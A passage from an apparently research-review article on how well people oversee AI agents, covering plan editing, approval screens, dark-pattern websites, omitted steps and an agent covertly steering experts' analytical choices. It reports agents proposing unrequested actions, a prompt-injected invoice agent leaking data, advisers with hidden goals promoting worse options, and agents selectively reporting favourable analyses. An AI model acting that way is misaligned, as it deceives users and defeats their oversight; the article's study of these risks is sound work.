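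The researchers do not describe the harmful edits. The editing tools may have contributed, because deleting a step removed all its sub-steps, and participants asked for an undo function. One participant called the plans "far too detailed", and someone with that view could easily delete a line that looked redundant but contained a detail the agent needed. The alarm plan also looked as if it needed correcting, because its first heading was "Set the alarm for every day" when the user had asked for weekdays, although the line below correctly read Monday to Friday.

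Editing also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and people who edited were less confident in the plans than people who had no say in them.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for software engineers, cites the experiment in recommending that many critical systems leave planning to the agent and involve users in the execution. The experiment's averages give this advice little support. People involved only in the execution got correct results 53% of the time, compared with 54% for people involved in neither stage, 47% for those who could only edit the plan, and 56% for those involved in both. None of these differences was significant. For the riskiest uses, the guide also recommends having a human expert approve the plan. The experiment can't show whether that would help, because its participants were ordinary internet users.

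### Did the flaws look like flaws?

The researchers' explanation is that the plans were "convincingly wrong", meaning they were neatly organised and seemed complete, so they were easy to trust. Some participants' comments support this. One wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Another mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", but added that a couple clearly needed revisiting.

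But people had little chance to recognise these flaws from experience. A bank clerk who received the currency plan would carry out both transactions. The plan fails only because this software performs one action per main step, a rule that participants had learned minutes earlier. The last step of the television plan seems helpful, since the user had asked to hear the reservation number. To see the problem, a participant had to open the list of available actions and notice that none of them sends a message. Even the missing card lookup is a flaw only if the bank's software cannot find a card from its last five digits.

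By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues planted errors that readers could find by comparing the plan with the request and the source text. None of the three flaws in *Plan-Then-Execute* contradicts what the user wanted. *Plan-Then-Execute* therefore tests whether people can debug a plan for unfamiliar software more than whether they would notice, for example, that an agent is about to book the wrong day.

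Real users have the same difficulty when they cannot see the limits of an agent's tools. But the rule that spoiled the currency plan matters less for agents that can take several actions to complete one step.

### Repairing a plan by telling the agent what to change

A smaller experiment gave people more help. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research laboratory to revise plans for a team of specialised AI agents. The agents were to answer questions that needed several steps of research or calculation, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. Each plan was a diagram with a box for each sub-task and arrows showing which sub-tasks used the results of others.

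Each participant worked through eight questions, each with a starting plan that could contain an error. The researchers randomised which kind of error appeared. This design is close to an experiment that plants errors in whole plans, but the researchers graded the final answers and finished plans and do not report how many errors participants corrected.

With basic editing tools, participants reached a correct answer on 37 of 52 questions (71%). With additional tools, including automatic merging and splitting of steps, they did so on 33 of 52 (63%). A difference of four questions could easily be chance. The finished plans scored 2.9 and 2.8 out of 3 for containing the essential steps, but without scores for the starting plans, these figures don't show how much the participants improved them.

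The participants had advantages that someone approving a plan lacks. They used language models every day, and they could run any step and inspect its result before finishing the plan. Three of the 13 preferred to run the plan early and use its failures as a guide. Despite these advantages, participants who carefully inspected intermediate results at the start of their sessions, which lasted 70 to 171 minutes, later accepted answers that merely looked plausible.

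Participants could edit the diagram by hand or write instructions for an AI model to carry out. In 169 of their 178 written messages, they told the model exactly what to change, and in the other nine they described what was wrong. Several people worried about what the model would do, and one compared asking it to rewrite the whole plan to rolling dice.

The researchers tested that worry separately, without human participants. They broke 200 correct plans in known ways to make 1,150 flawed ones, and gave the model a written instruction for undoing each break. They then ran the repaired plans for arithmetic problems. Of these, 84% gave the right answer when the model had rewritten the whole plan, compared with 55% when it had seen and rewritten only the part that needed changing. For plans that had been missing a step, the figures were 86% and 13%.

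All of these instructions were correct, so a user who finds the flaw and asks for the right change can still receive a flawed plan, and has to review it again.

### When most plans are already correct

Half of the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* were imperfect, so editors had plenty to repair. Newer models write fewer faulty plans. He and colleagues had three OpenAI models write 200 plans each for their questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, plus 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini only five.

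Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* repaired 12% of the flawed plans and spoiled 11% of the correct ones. At those rates, people editing the 200 plans by GPT-5-mini would repair fewer than one of the five flawed plans and spoil more than 20 of the 195 correct ones. Even if they repaired all five, they would spoil more plans than they repaired if they damaged more than about 2.6% of the correct ones. This is only an illustration, since the tasks and tools were different, and one repair that prevents a wrong payment may outweigh several harmless errors. But a test that uses mostly flawed plans will make editing look more useful than it is in practice.

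People may also edit less when nobody has just trained them to. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users a Microsoft prototype that proposed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps for jobs such as building a household budget. Only ten changed the first plan at all, and only two edited its steps directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. The researchers planted no flaws, so it is unclear whether the people who left the plan unchanged missed anything.

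The prototype also asked questions before it wrote the plan, and participants answered 88 of the 99. Kumar and colleagues traced each new requirement to its source and found that 37% came from answers to these questions and 7% from reading the plan. Another 10% emerged only after the agent had started to change the spreadsheet.

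## Do people stop unsafe or unauthorised actions put to them for approval?

People stop many such actions, but far from all. In Yan's experiment, the most direct test of this, participants had to approve everything an assistant did. They refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and approved the rest. Some participants probably liked the assistant's ideas, so these approvals were not necessarily oversights.

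### One action at a time

In the experiments on plans, people judged a list of intended steps. Many agents also stop just before a particular action and ask whether to go ahead. Anthropic's browser agent does both, according to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In manual mode, it first proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and describes its approach. Once the user approves the plan, the agent works within it on its own, but asks again before sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

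A request to approve a single action gives specifics, such as a 6 a.m. ride for $35, and leaves the user less to read. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people checked agents' work that contained planted errors, either once at the end of a task or at several points during it. Each check took 38% less time on average when people checked during the task, because they had to consider only the latest steps. The agents had already carried out those steps, so the result is about the effort of checking rather than approval in advance.

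But the missing context can hide a cumulative violation, like the invoice file described by Hossain and colleagues. Participants in their study approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on the approval screen. Omission flaws are also harder to see. If an agent forgets to check its copies before deleting the originals, it asks for permission to delete but not for permission to skip the check.

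### A simulated day with an assistant

In August 2026, Yan used an online testing service to recruit adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. The analysis covers 113 of them. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, which began with the inbox and calendar, continued with a trip to the airport and ended with paperwork for the trip.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as adding the trip to the calendar or messaging a roommate, and the other seven were overreach. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data, but did not state whether the task required it. No real money or accounts were involved.

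Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Case-by-case approval** (34 people). Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people). An AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules** (35 people). Before the day began, participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

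| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that participants approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreach that the assistant carried out, as a share of all overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The people who decided every case refused 60% of the overreach but only 5.9% of the required actions. If refusing counts as an objection, d′ is about 1.8, compared with zero for the people in *Plan-Then-Execute* who could not edit their plans. Yan's participants had an easier job, since they could recognise overreach by recalling a simple request, while the flaws in *Plan-Then-Execute* depended on the rules of unfamiliar software. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision.

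Under automated review, seven of every ten requests that reached participants were overreach, compared with seven of 18 under case-by-case approval. Yan had also told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so they could have taken each request as a warning. They approved slightly more overreach than the people who decided every case. The gap of six percentage points could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the filter made people stricter about the overreach it sent them.

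### Which actions people approved

Approval varied by type of action, mostly because of one very popular action and one unpopular one.

| Overreach action | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
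| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The airport call raises all three averages. Excluding it, participants approved 32% of overreach requests under case-by-case approval, 40% alongside automated review and 61% under standing rules.

Under case-by-case approval, 11 or 12 of the 34 participants approved each of the five actions between these extremes. Participants guarded a file they could never recover, and their private messages, no more closely than $12. The totals for each action don't show whether the same third of participants approved all five or different people objected to different actions.

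### Did writing rules make people more lenient?

The 66.8% approval rate under standing rules is the least comparable of the three. In the other two groups, every participant was asked to approve all seven overreach actions. In the rules group, participants were asked only about the kinds of action for which they had chosen "ask me first". Those who had chosen "never" would probably have refused, but they were not asked. Yan therefore calls the comparison exploratory and does not claim that writing rules caused the higher approval rate.

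The request to read bank transactions shows how this selection works. Ten of the 35 participants had ruled out access to private information and two had allowed it in advance, so only 23 saw the request. Fifteen of them (65%) approved it. The assistant read the transactions of 17 of the 35 participants (49%), including the two who had allowed it in advance.

But selection explains only part of the gap. Across all participants in the rules group, whatever rules they chose, the assistant still carried out 60.4% of all overreach. After adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points more than under case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points more than under automated review, though the difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

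Recruitment raises another doubt. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited extra participants for the rules group alone because it was too small. Of the first 94 participants in the analysis, only 16 were in that group. If people were equally likely to end up in each group, one this small would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. More people may have dropped out of the rules group, and those who stayed may have been more easygoing. Excluding the late recruits widens the gap with case-by-case approval to 25 points, but it does not correct for any difference in who dropped out.

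Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose it for all four of their rules. Participants chose it even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking anything the task required, although they could not have known that in advance. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in this group, and participants had manually approved 133 of them.

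Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so it is unclear why people who had just written rules approved the most overreaching actions. Perhaps they relaxed because they felt that the main safeguards were in place. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so this group did not seem to feel less in charge.

### When an approval is not a miss

Experimenters can decide in advance whether an action is part of a task, but not whether a particular user will want it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details.

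The same difficulty affects Yan's results. Participants may have known that nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport and been glad that it offered, since the call was free and could have saved a wasted journey. The call's approval rate of 84% to 100% is therefore weak evidence of how closely people were reading.

The approval rate is thus an upper bound on misses. Under case-by-case approval, participants let through 40.3% of the overreach, but they may have welcomed some of it. They also may not have recognised all of the other 60% as overreach, since someone might refuse the lounge pass just because $25 is too much.

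Yan asked a question that could have helped to separate these cases, but reports no results from it. When the day ended, participants saw a list of the actions the assistant had carried out and marked each one as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. An action that someone approved and later marked as unwanted would be much better evidence of a miss than the approval alone.

Participants' earlier answers are a weaker guide. In the rules group, 17 of the 35 people went against an earlier "never" at least once, but the wording may have contributed. The earlier question about private messages described them as ones "which you didn't ask it to touch", while the later request was simply to read them.

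Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, came closer to separating oversight from consent. They asked about 200 people to train an imaginary assistant by telling it which personal data it could share for various jobs. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the job did not need. Participants also picked out the data they thought a job required, so the researchers could compare what people believed was necessary with what they allowed.

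When participants mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. When they correctly saw that it was unnecessary, they still agreed 38% of the time, even though every permission question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. These were hypothetical choices about data, so the figures can't be used to correct Yan's. But they make it likely that a good share of the approvals in such experiments are deliberate.

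In an earlier experiment with 300 people, reported in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), participants drafted a reply to a message and then compared it with one an AI agent had written. Many preferred the agent's reply, or thought both were good, even though the agent's gave away more private information. As a result, harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% to 55.0%. This leaves the same question open, because some people may have missed the leak and others may not have minded it.

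A clearer approval screen would make approvals easier to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. If the screen stated that an action was not part of the request, a user who read the statement and still approved the action would be consenting to it. An experiment could show users the same unrequested action with and without the statement, and the difference in approval rates would help to estimate how often people approve such actions because they don't notice that they never asked for them.

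### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Yan's participants had to click before a proposed action could go ahead, unless the review model or a rule had already allowed it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, instead studied an agent that carried on unless the person stopped it. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data.

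The researchers built mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 such designs. Twenty-two people did 16 tasks each, such as buying a product or posting a comment. They did eight themselves and oversaw Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, on the other eight. The researchers did not tell them the study was about manipulation.

Participants watched recordings of Operator rather than a live agent, and could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Participants could therefore approve an action by doing nothing, and they could stop the agent but not correct it.

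People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent, averaged over the 16 designs. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. Everyone avoided the manipulation either way in four others, and people did worse when overseeing in the remaining two. Each rate is based on about 11 people, so one person can change it by about nine percentage points.

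Much of the supervisors' success may also be due to Operator. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved similarly in the recordings, supervisors could succeed on those 11 by letting the video play. The five it asked about are a better test of the supervisors.

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
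|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

Across these five designs, people supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone (54% on average, compared with 33%), but it still succeeded against supervisors almost half the time.

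There is no sign that supervisors did better because they noticed more. When asked after each task whether they had noticed any manipulation, people answered no 59% of the time after working alone and 66% of the time after overseeing the agent, though with 22 participants that difference could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors often escaped a manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. The avoidance rate counts this as a success whether or not the person had seen the manipulative design, so it overstates what supervisors caught, just as Yan's approval rate overstates what people missed.

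The interviews suggest why supervisors overlooked problems. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and so missed the pressure tactics attached to other products. Two inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the site, noticed that the bags seemed smaller and said they would not have chosen them.

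The display made this worse. It showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants described switching between them and often missing an action as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and working out whether it had picked the cheapest item, for example, left them less attention for the web page.

In that experiment, the website was manipulative but the agent was not working against its user. People may be even less likely to notice a problem when the agent itself is compromised. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants perceived that such an agent was deceiving them.

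## Which kinds of flaw go unseen?

No known experiment on plans separates the effect of the kind of flaw from the effect of the task, so nobody can yet rank flaws by how often reviewers miss them. Omissions are probably among the hardest flaws to catch, because the plan shows no sign of them. The classic evidence is a 1978 study of cars that would not start. Reviewers can also overlook choices that are debatable but not wrong. In a trial published in October 2026, experts usually adopted whichever of two reasonable options their AI agent favoured, even though a coin flip had determined the agent's preference.

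### Eight kinds of flaw

The invented plan for clearing a shared drive can illustrate all eight. In the clean plan, the agent lists the project folders that nobody has opened since 2023, except Harlow. It then copies them to the archive, checks the copies, deletes the originals and sends the user a list.

| Flaw | How it could appear in the archive plan | What a reviewer must know to see it |
|---|---|---|
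| Wrong step | The agent lists folders created before 2023 | The user asked about when people last opened them |
| Missing step | The agent deletes the originals without checking the copies | Copying can fail |
| Irrelevant step | The agent also writes a short history of each project | The user only wants to free up space |
| Wrong order | The agent deletes the originals, then checks the copies | The check has to come first to be of any use |
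| Dropped constraint | The agent lists all the old folders, with no exception for Harlow | The user made an exception |
| Unsafe action | The agent also empties the drive's recycle bin | Colleagues may still need files from it |
| Hidden assumption | The agent relies on the drive's "last opened" dates | This drive records only when files last changed |
| Cumulative violation | The agent first replaces duplicate files with links to a single copy, and later deletes the archived folders | Some of Harlow's links lead to files in those folders |

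In the last example, both steps save space and neither changes the Harlow folder's location, but together they leave the folder full of links to deleted files. To catch the flaw, a reviewer has to work out how the first step changes the effect of the later one.

The wrong order is the easiest of these flaws to find by reading the plan alone, because the plan contains both steps. A reviewer has to go back to the request to find the wrong step, the irrelevant step or the dropped constraint. Spotting the problems with the missing check, the recycle bin and the unreliable dates takes some knowledge of how drives work, and a user without it could compare the plan with the request perfectly and still approve all three.

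The hidden assumption is unusual because the clean plan already contains it. The plan works if the drive records when people open files, but if the drive records only changes, the plan could archive folders that staff read every day. An experimenter would therefore plant this flaw by changing the description of the drive, not the plan. The assumptions question that Ghosh and colleagues tested seems well suited to such flaws, but they planted other kinds of error.

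The categories overlap. Leaving out the exception for Harlow also makes the first step wrong, and a check that comes too late is little better than no check. Experimenters can avoid arguments about labels by classifying each flaw by the change they made to the plan, regardless of the harm it would cause.

### Why omissions should be harder to see

A wrong step gives the reviewer something to compare with the original request. For example, a user who asked for folders "opened before 2023" may notice that the plan says "created before 2023". But if the plan leaves out a check between copying and deleting, the remaining steps still look like a complete procedure, and the reviewer has to think of the check unprompted to notice that it's missing.

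A dropped constraint is easier to catch in one respect, because it appears in the request. A reviewer can check the plan against each phrase of the request. But this takes discipline, and in a long conversation the request may be many screens away.

Reviewers have no list of missing steps to check. To find them, they have to imagine how they would do the job and compare that with the agent's plan. This amounts to writing their own plan, which is the work they were hoping to hand over. Someone who is using an agent because they don't know how to do the job may be unable to do this.

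### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice omissions. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, sorted into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and a catch-all for every other problem.

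In one experiment, they showed the tree to experienced mechanics. One group saw the full tree, imagined 100 cars that would not start, and estimated how many failures belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with three main branches removed from the tree.

The causes on those branches still exist, so the second group should have counted them under the catch-all. For example, if the first group put 35 failures on the three branches and five under the catch-all, the second group should have put all 40 there. The mechanics raised their catch-all estimates by only about half as much as they should have, and people who were not mechanics adjusted much less.

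So expertise helped, but the mechanics still underestimated causes they must have dealt with many times. This is discouraging for plan review, where users often know less about the job than a mechanic knows about cars. The tree even had a branch that invited people to think of other causes, and plans rarely have anything similar.

But the mechanics were asked to estimate frequencies, not to check whether the tree was complete, and they had no document to compare it with. A reviewer who has the request at hand and is looking for gaps may do better. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that people overlook omissions, but it doesn't show what share of omissions they would catch in a plan.

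Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree made little difference, but that people gave a cause more weight when the researchers split its branch in two. Similarly, a plan that divided the copying into four steps but left out the check might make the reader think the agent had taken great care over copying.

Later researchers accepted the result but disagreed about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. To distinguish between them, they varied how credible the story behind the tree was and separately recorded which causes people came up with.

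- **Availability.** People give little weight to causes that don't come to mind, and a cause is less likely to come to mind if the tree doesn't show it.
- **Ambiguity.** The boundaries between branches are unclear, so people may count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. They might put a flat battery under the starting system, for instance.
- **Credibility.** People assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, so they expect little to be left for the catch-all.

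Availability, ambiguity and credibility could all apply to plans. If the problem is availability, reviewers need something to make them think of the missing step. If it is ambiguity, a reviewer might assume that "copy them to the archive" includes checking the copies. The agent could avoid this misunderstanding by describing its steps more precisely. If it is credibility, a reputation for good plans could make an agent's omissions harder to catch.

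### An experiment that would compare kinds of flaw

Ghosh and colleagues tested each kind of flaw in only one task. An experiment could avoid this by rotating several flawed versions of the same plan among participants.

Suppose that experimenters choose eight tasks and write five versions of the plan for each. One is clean, and the others contain a wrong step, a missing step, a wrong order or a dropped constraint. Each participant reviews one plan per task, in random order. Four of these plans are clean, and the other four contain one kind of flaw each. The experimenters divide participants into eight groups and move the versions along by one task from group to group:

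| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Wrong step | Clean | Missing step | Clean | Wrong order | Clean | Dropped constraint | Clean |
| Group 2 | Clean | Wrong step | Clean | Missing step | Clean | Wrong order | Clean | Dropped constraint |
| Group 3 | Dropped constraint | Clean | Wrong step | Clean | Missing step | Clean | Wrong order | Clean |

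Across the eight groups, every task appears once with each kind of flaw and four times without any, so an unusually difficult task would lower the catch rate for all four kinds equally. With 30 people in each group, 240 people would judge each kind of flaw, and the margin of error for each catch rate would be about six percentage points. They would also give 960 verdicts on clean plans, enough for a good estimate of false alarms. The results would still depend on the eight tasks, so after a certain point adding tasks would be more useful than adding people.

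The flaws also have to be equally serious, or reviewers may catch one kind more often because it is more alarming. The exception for Harlow makes a close match possible. One version of the plan lists all the old folders without mentioning the exception, and another lists all the old folders "including Harlow". Harlow ends up in the archive either way, but only the second version states the error explicitly. The difference between the two catch rates would show how much harder it is to notice an error when it is an omission.

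Experimenters could test a missing step in the same way. They could delete the check that every copy is complete, or replace it with a check that every copy has the right name. In both versions, the agent would delete the originals without knowing whether the copies were complete.

### When neither option is wrong

Some choices in a plan have no right answer. In the archive request, "since 2023" could mean since the start of 2023 or since the end of it. A folder last opened in June 2023 stays on the drive under the first reading and goes to the archive under the second. The agent has to pick one, and a grader couldn't fairly mark either as an error. But the user may well have a preference, and can't express it if they never notice there was a choice.

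In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how often experts leave such choices to an agent. Fifty people who practise causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. The experiment didn't involve approving a plan.

Participants played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advice service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3–4% to justify the service. Along the way, participants had to make four analytical decisions.

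| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
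| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Using more fertiliser, for example, might raise the yield per hectare but lower the yield per dollar.

In the experiment in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision, including the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Cornelißen reports that no participant suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

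On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent's support raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points, from about 14% to about 86%. Assuming that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, its support determined the choice in about 72% of the decisions, and participants would have made the same choice in the other 28% whatever the agent favoured.

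In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. But when they had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% if it agreed, a difference of 53 points.

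The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 points more likely to choose a recommendation when the agent supported it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent also didn't significantly increase the number of people whose recommendation conflicted with their own estimate. Experts may be more independent on the decision that obviously matters, or 50 people may be too few to show the effect.

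But an agent can affect the conclusion without arguing about it. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This result needs replication because there were so few participants, but it suggests that an agent can largely determine what the evidence will show even when experts make the final decision themselves.

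### Did the experts know?

Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, while 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent probably influenced some participants without their knowledge. Others may have known that the idea came from the agent, found the argument convincing and repeated it. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people who justify a statistical method usually give reasons for it without saying who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

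The low figure matters more for anyone who reads the report afterwards. A manager will see an expert's name and a list of sensible reasons, and usually can't tell that a different coin flip would have produced different reasons. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

The trial has limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides and used a single task with artificial data. They chose analysts who knew the methods but not farming, and an expert in agriculture might have had firmer views on how to measure a harvest. Almost a third of the analysts had two years of experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

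### Influence is not error

The 86% isn't a miss rate, because neither option was wrong and there was no error to catch. For the same reason, d′ can't be calculated. The experiment relies on the coin flip instead of an answer key, so it can test whether the agent caused a choice but not whether the choice was good.

*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes another experiment from autumn 2026, in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be the best. Two of the three advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87%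 and 79% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. These shifts were harmful by design, whereas following the agent in the farming trial could be reasonable.

Using AI could still be worthwhile overall. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), by the Chinese news site IT之家, 55% of the farming analyses that people did without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The analyses done with AI also took less time, with a median of 65 minutes compared with 90. An expert who looks only for errors would find few in the agent's work and might therefore trust it more, including on questions where there is no particular reason to think the agent is right.

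The problem is worse when many people use the same agent. When it wasn't assigned a position, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so it was far from neutral even by default. If ten teams accepted its suggestions, they could all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

A belief about the answer can also be enough to bias what an agent reports. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a belief about the answer to a research question but didn't ask for any particular result. The agents tried various analyses and tended to report one that fitted the belief. Someone who checks the reported analysis may find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is in the analyses the agent left out.

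Reviewers trying to notice a contestable choice therefore face much the same difficulty as the mechanics with the shortened tree. The agent in the farming trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so participants had to think of the reasons themselves.

Users can settle some of these choices in the request. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that the framing of a medical question influenced how agents analysed the data, and concluded that this depends on how much freedom the user leaves them. To reduce that freedom, the researchers stated in some versions exactly which effect they wanted to measure. If the cooperative had asked for yield per dollar, a plan to measure yield per hectare would have contained an ordinary wrong step that an analyst could have caught by rereading the request.

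## Do the length and layout of a plan change what reviewers catch?

Reviewers stop more unsafe actions when the approval screen gives them more context. In an experiment Hossain and colleagues published in November 2026, people who saw only a short description of each action approved 55% of the unsafe ones. People who also saw the user's restriction, the agent's earlier steps and the action's consequence approved 24%. It is much less certain that rearranging the same facts helps. No known experiment has compared short and long versions of the same flawed plan. Most of the evidence comes from reviews of single actions, traces or finished work, so it applies to plans only by analogy.

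### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer allowed or refused 12 actions, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Half of the actions were unsafe. In the invoice scenario, for example, a vendor's note contained an attacker's instructions, and the agent followed them and copied the raw invoice rows into the file for the auditor.

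Twenty people used each of these screens:

- **Bare prompt.** A short description of the action.
- **Details.** The description plus the exact contents of the command, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Log.** All of the above, plus the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- **Consequence screen.** The same facts as the log in a different arrangement. The user's instructions came first, word for word. Below them were the history of the file and the pending action, and a statement just above the buttons combined the two.

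In the invoice scenario, this statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It also said that the agent would now send the file to the auditor, but it didn't say that this was a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the statement with the instruction to send only summary totals. The screen also highlighted the logged events behind the statement, which reviewers could open to check it.

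| | Bare prompt | Details | Log | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Benign requests approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
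| c | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The last two rows follow from the pooled approval rates, with a refusal counted as an objection.

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals, 22.5 of 30.8 percentage points, came from adding information. The log added both the user's instructions and the agent's history, so it is unclear which helped. Showing the instructions may help more in an experiment than in ordinary use. These reviewers were judging scenarios that the researchers had written, whereas someone who has just told an agent to send only summary totals may well remember that instruction.

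The extra information also took effort to read. People took more than twice as long with the log as with the bare prompt, and reported a higher workload (44 versus 27 on a standard questionnaire).

### More discerning or just warier?

As the screens showed more content, reviewers got better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones (d′ rose), but they also became readier to refuse (c fell).

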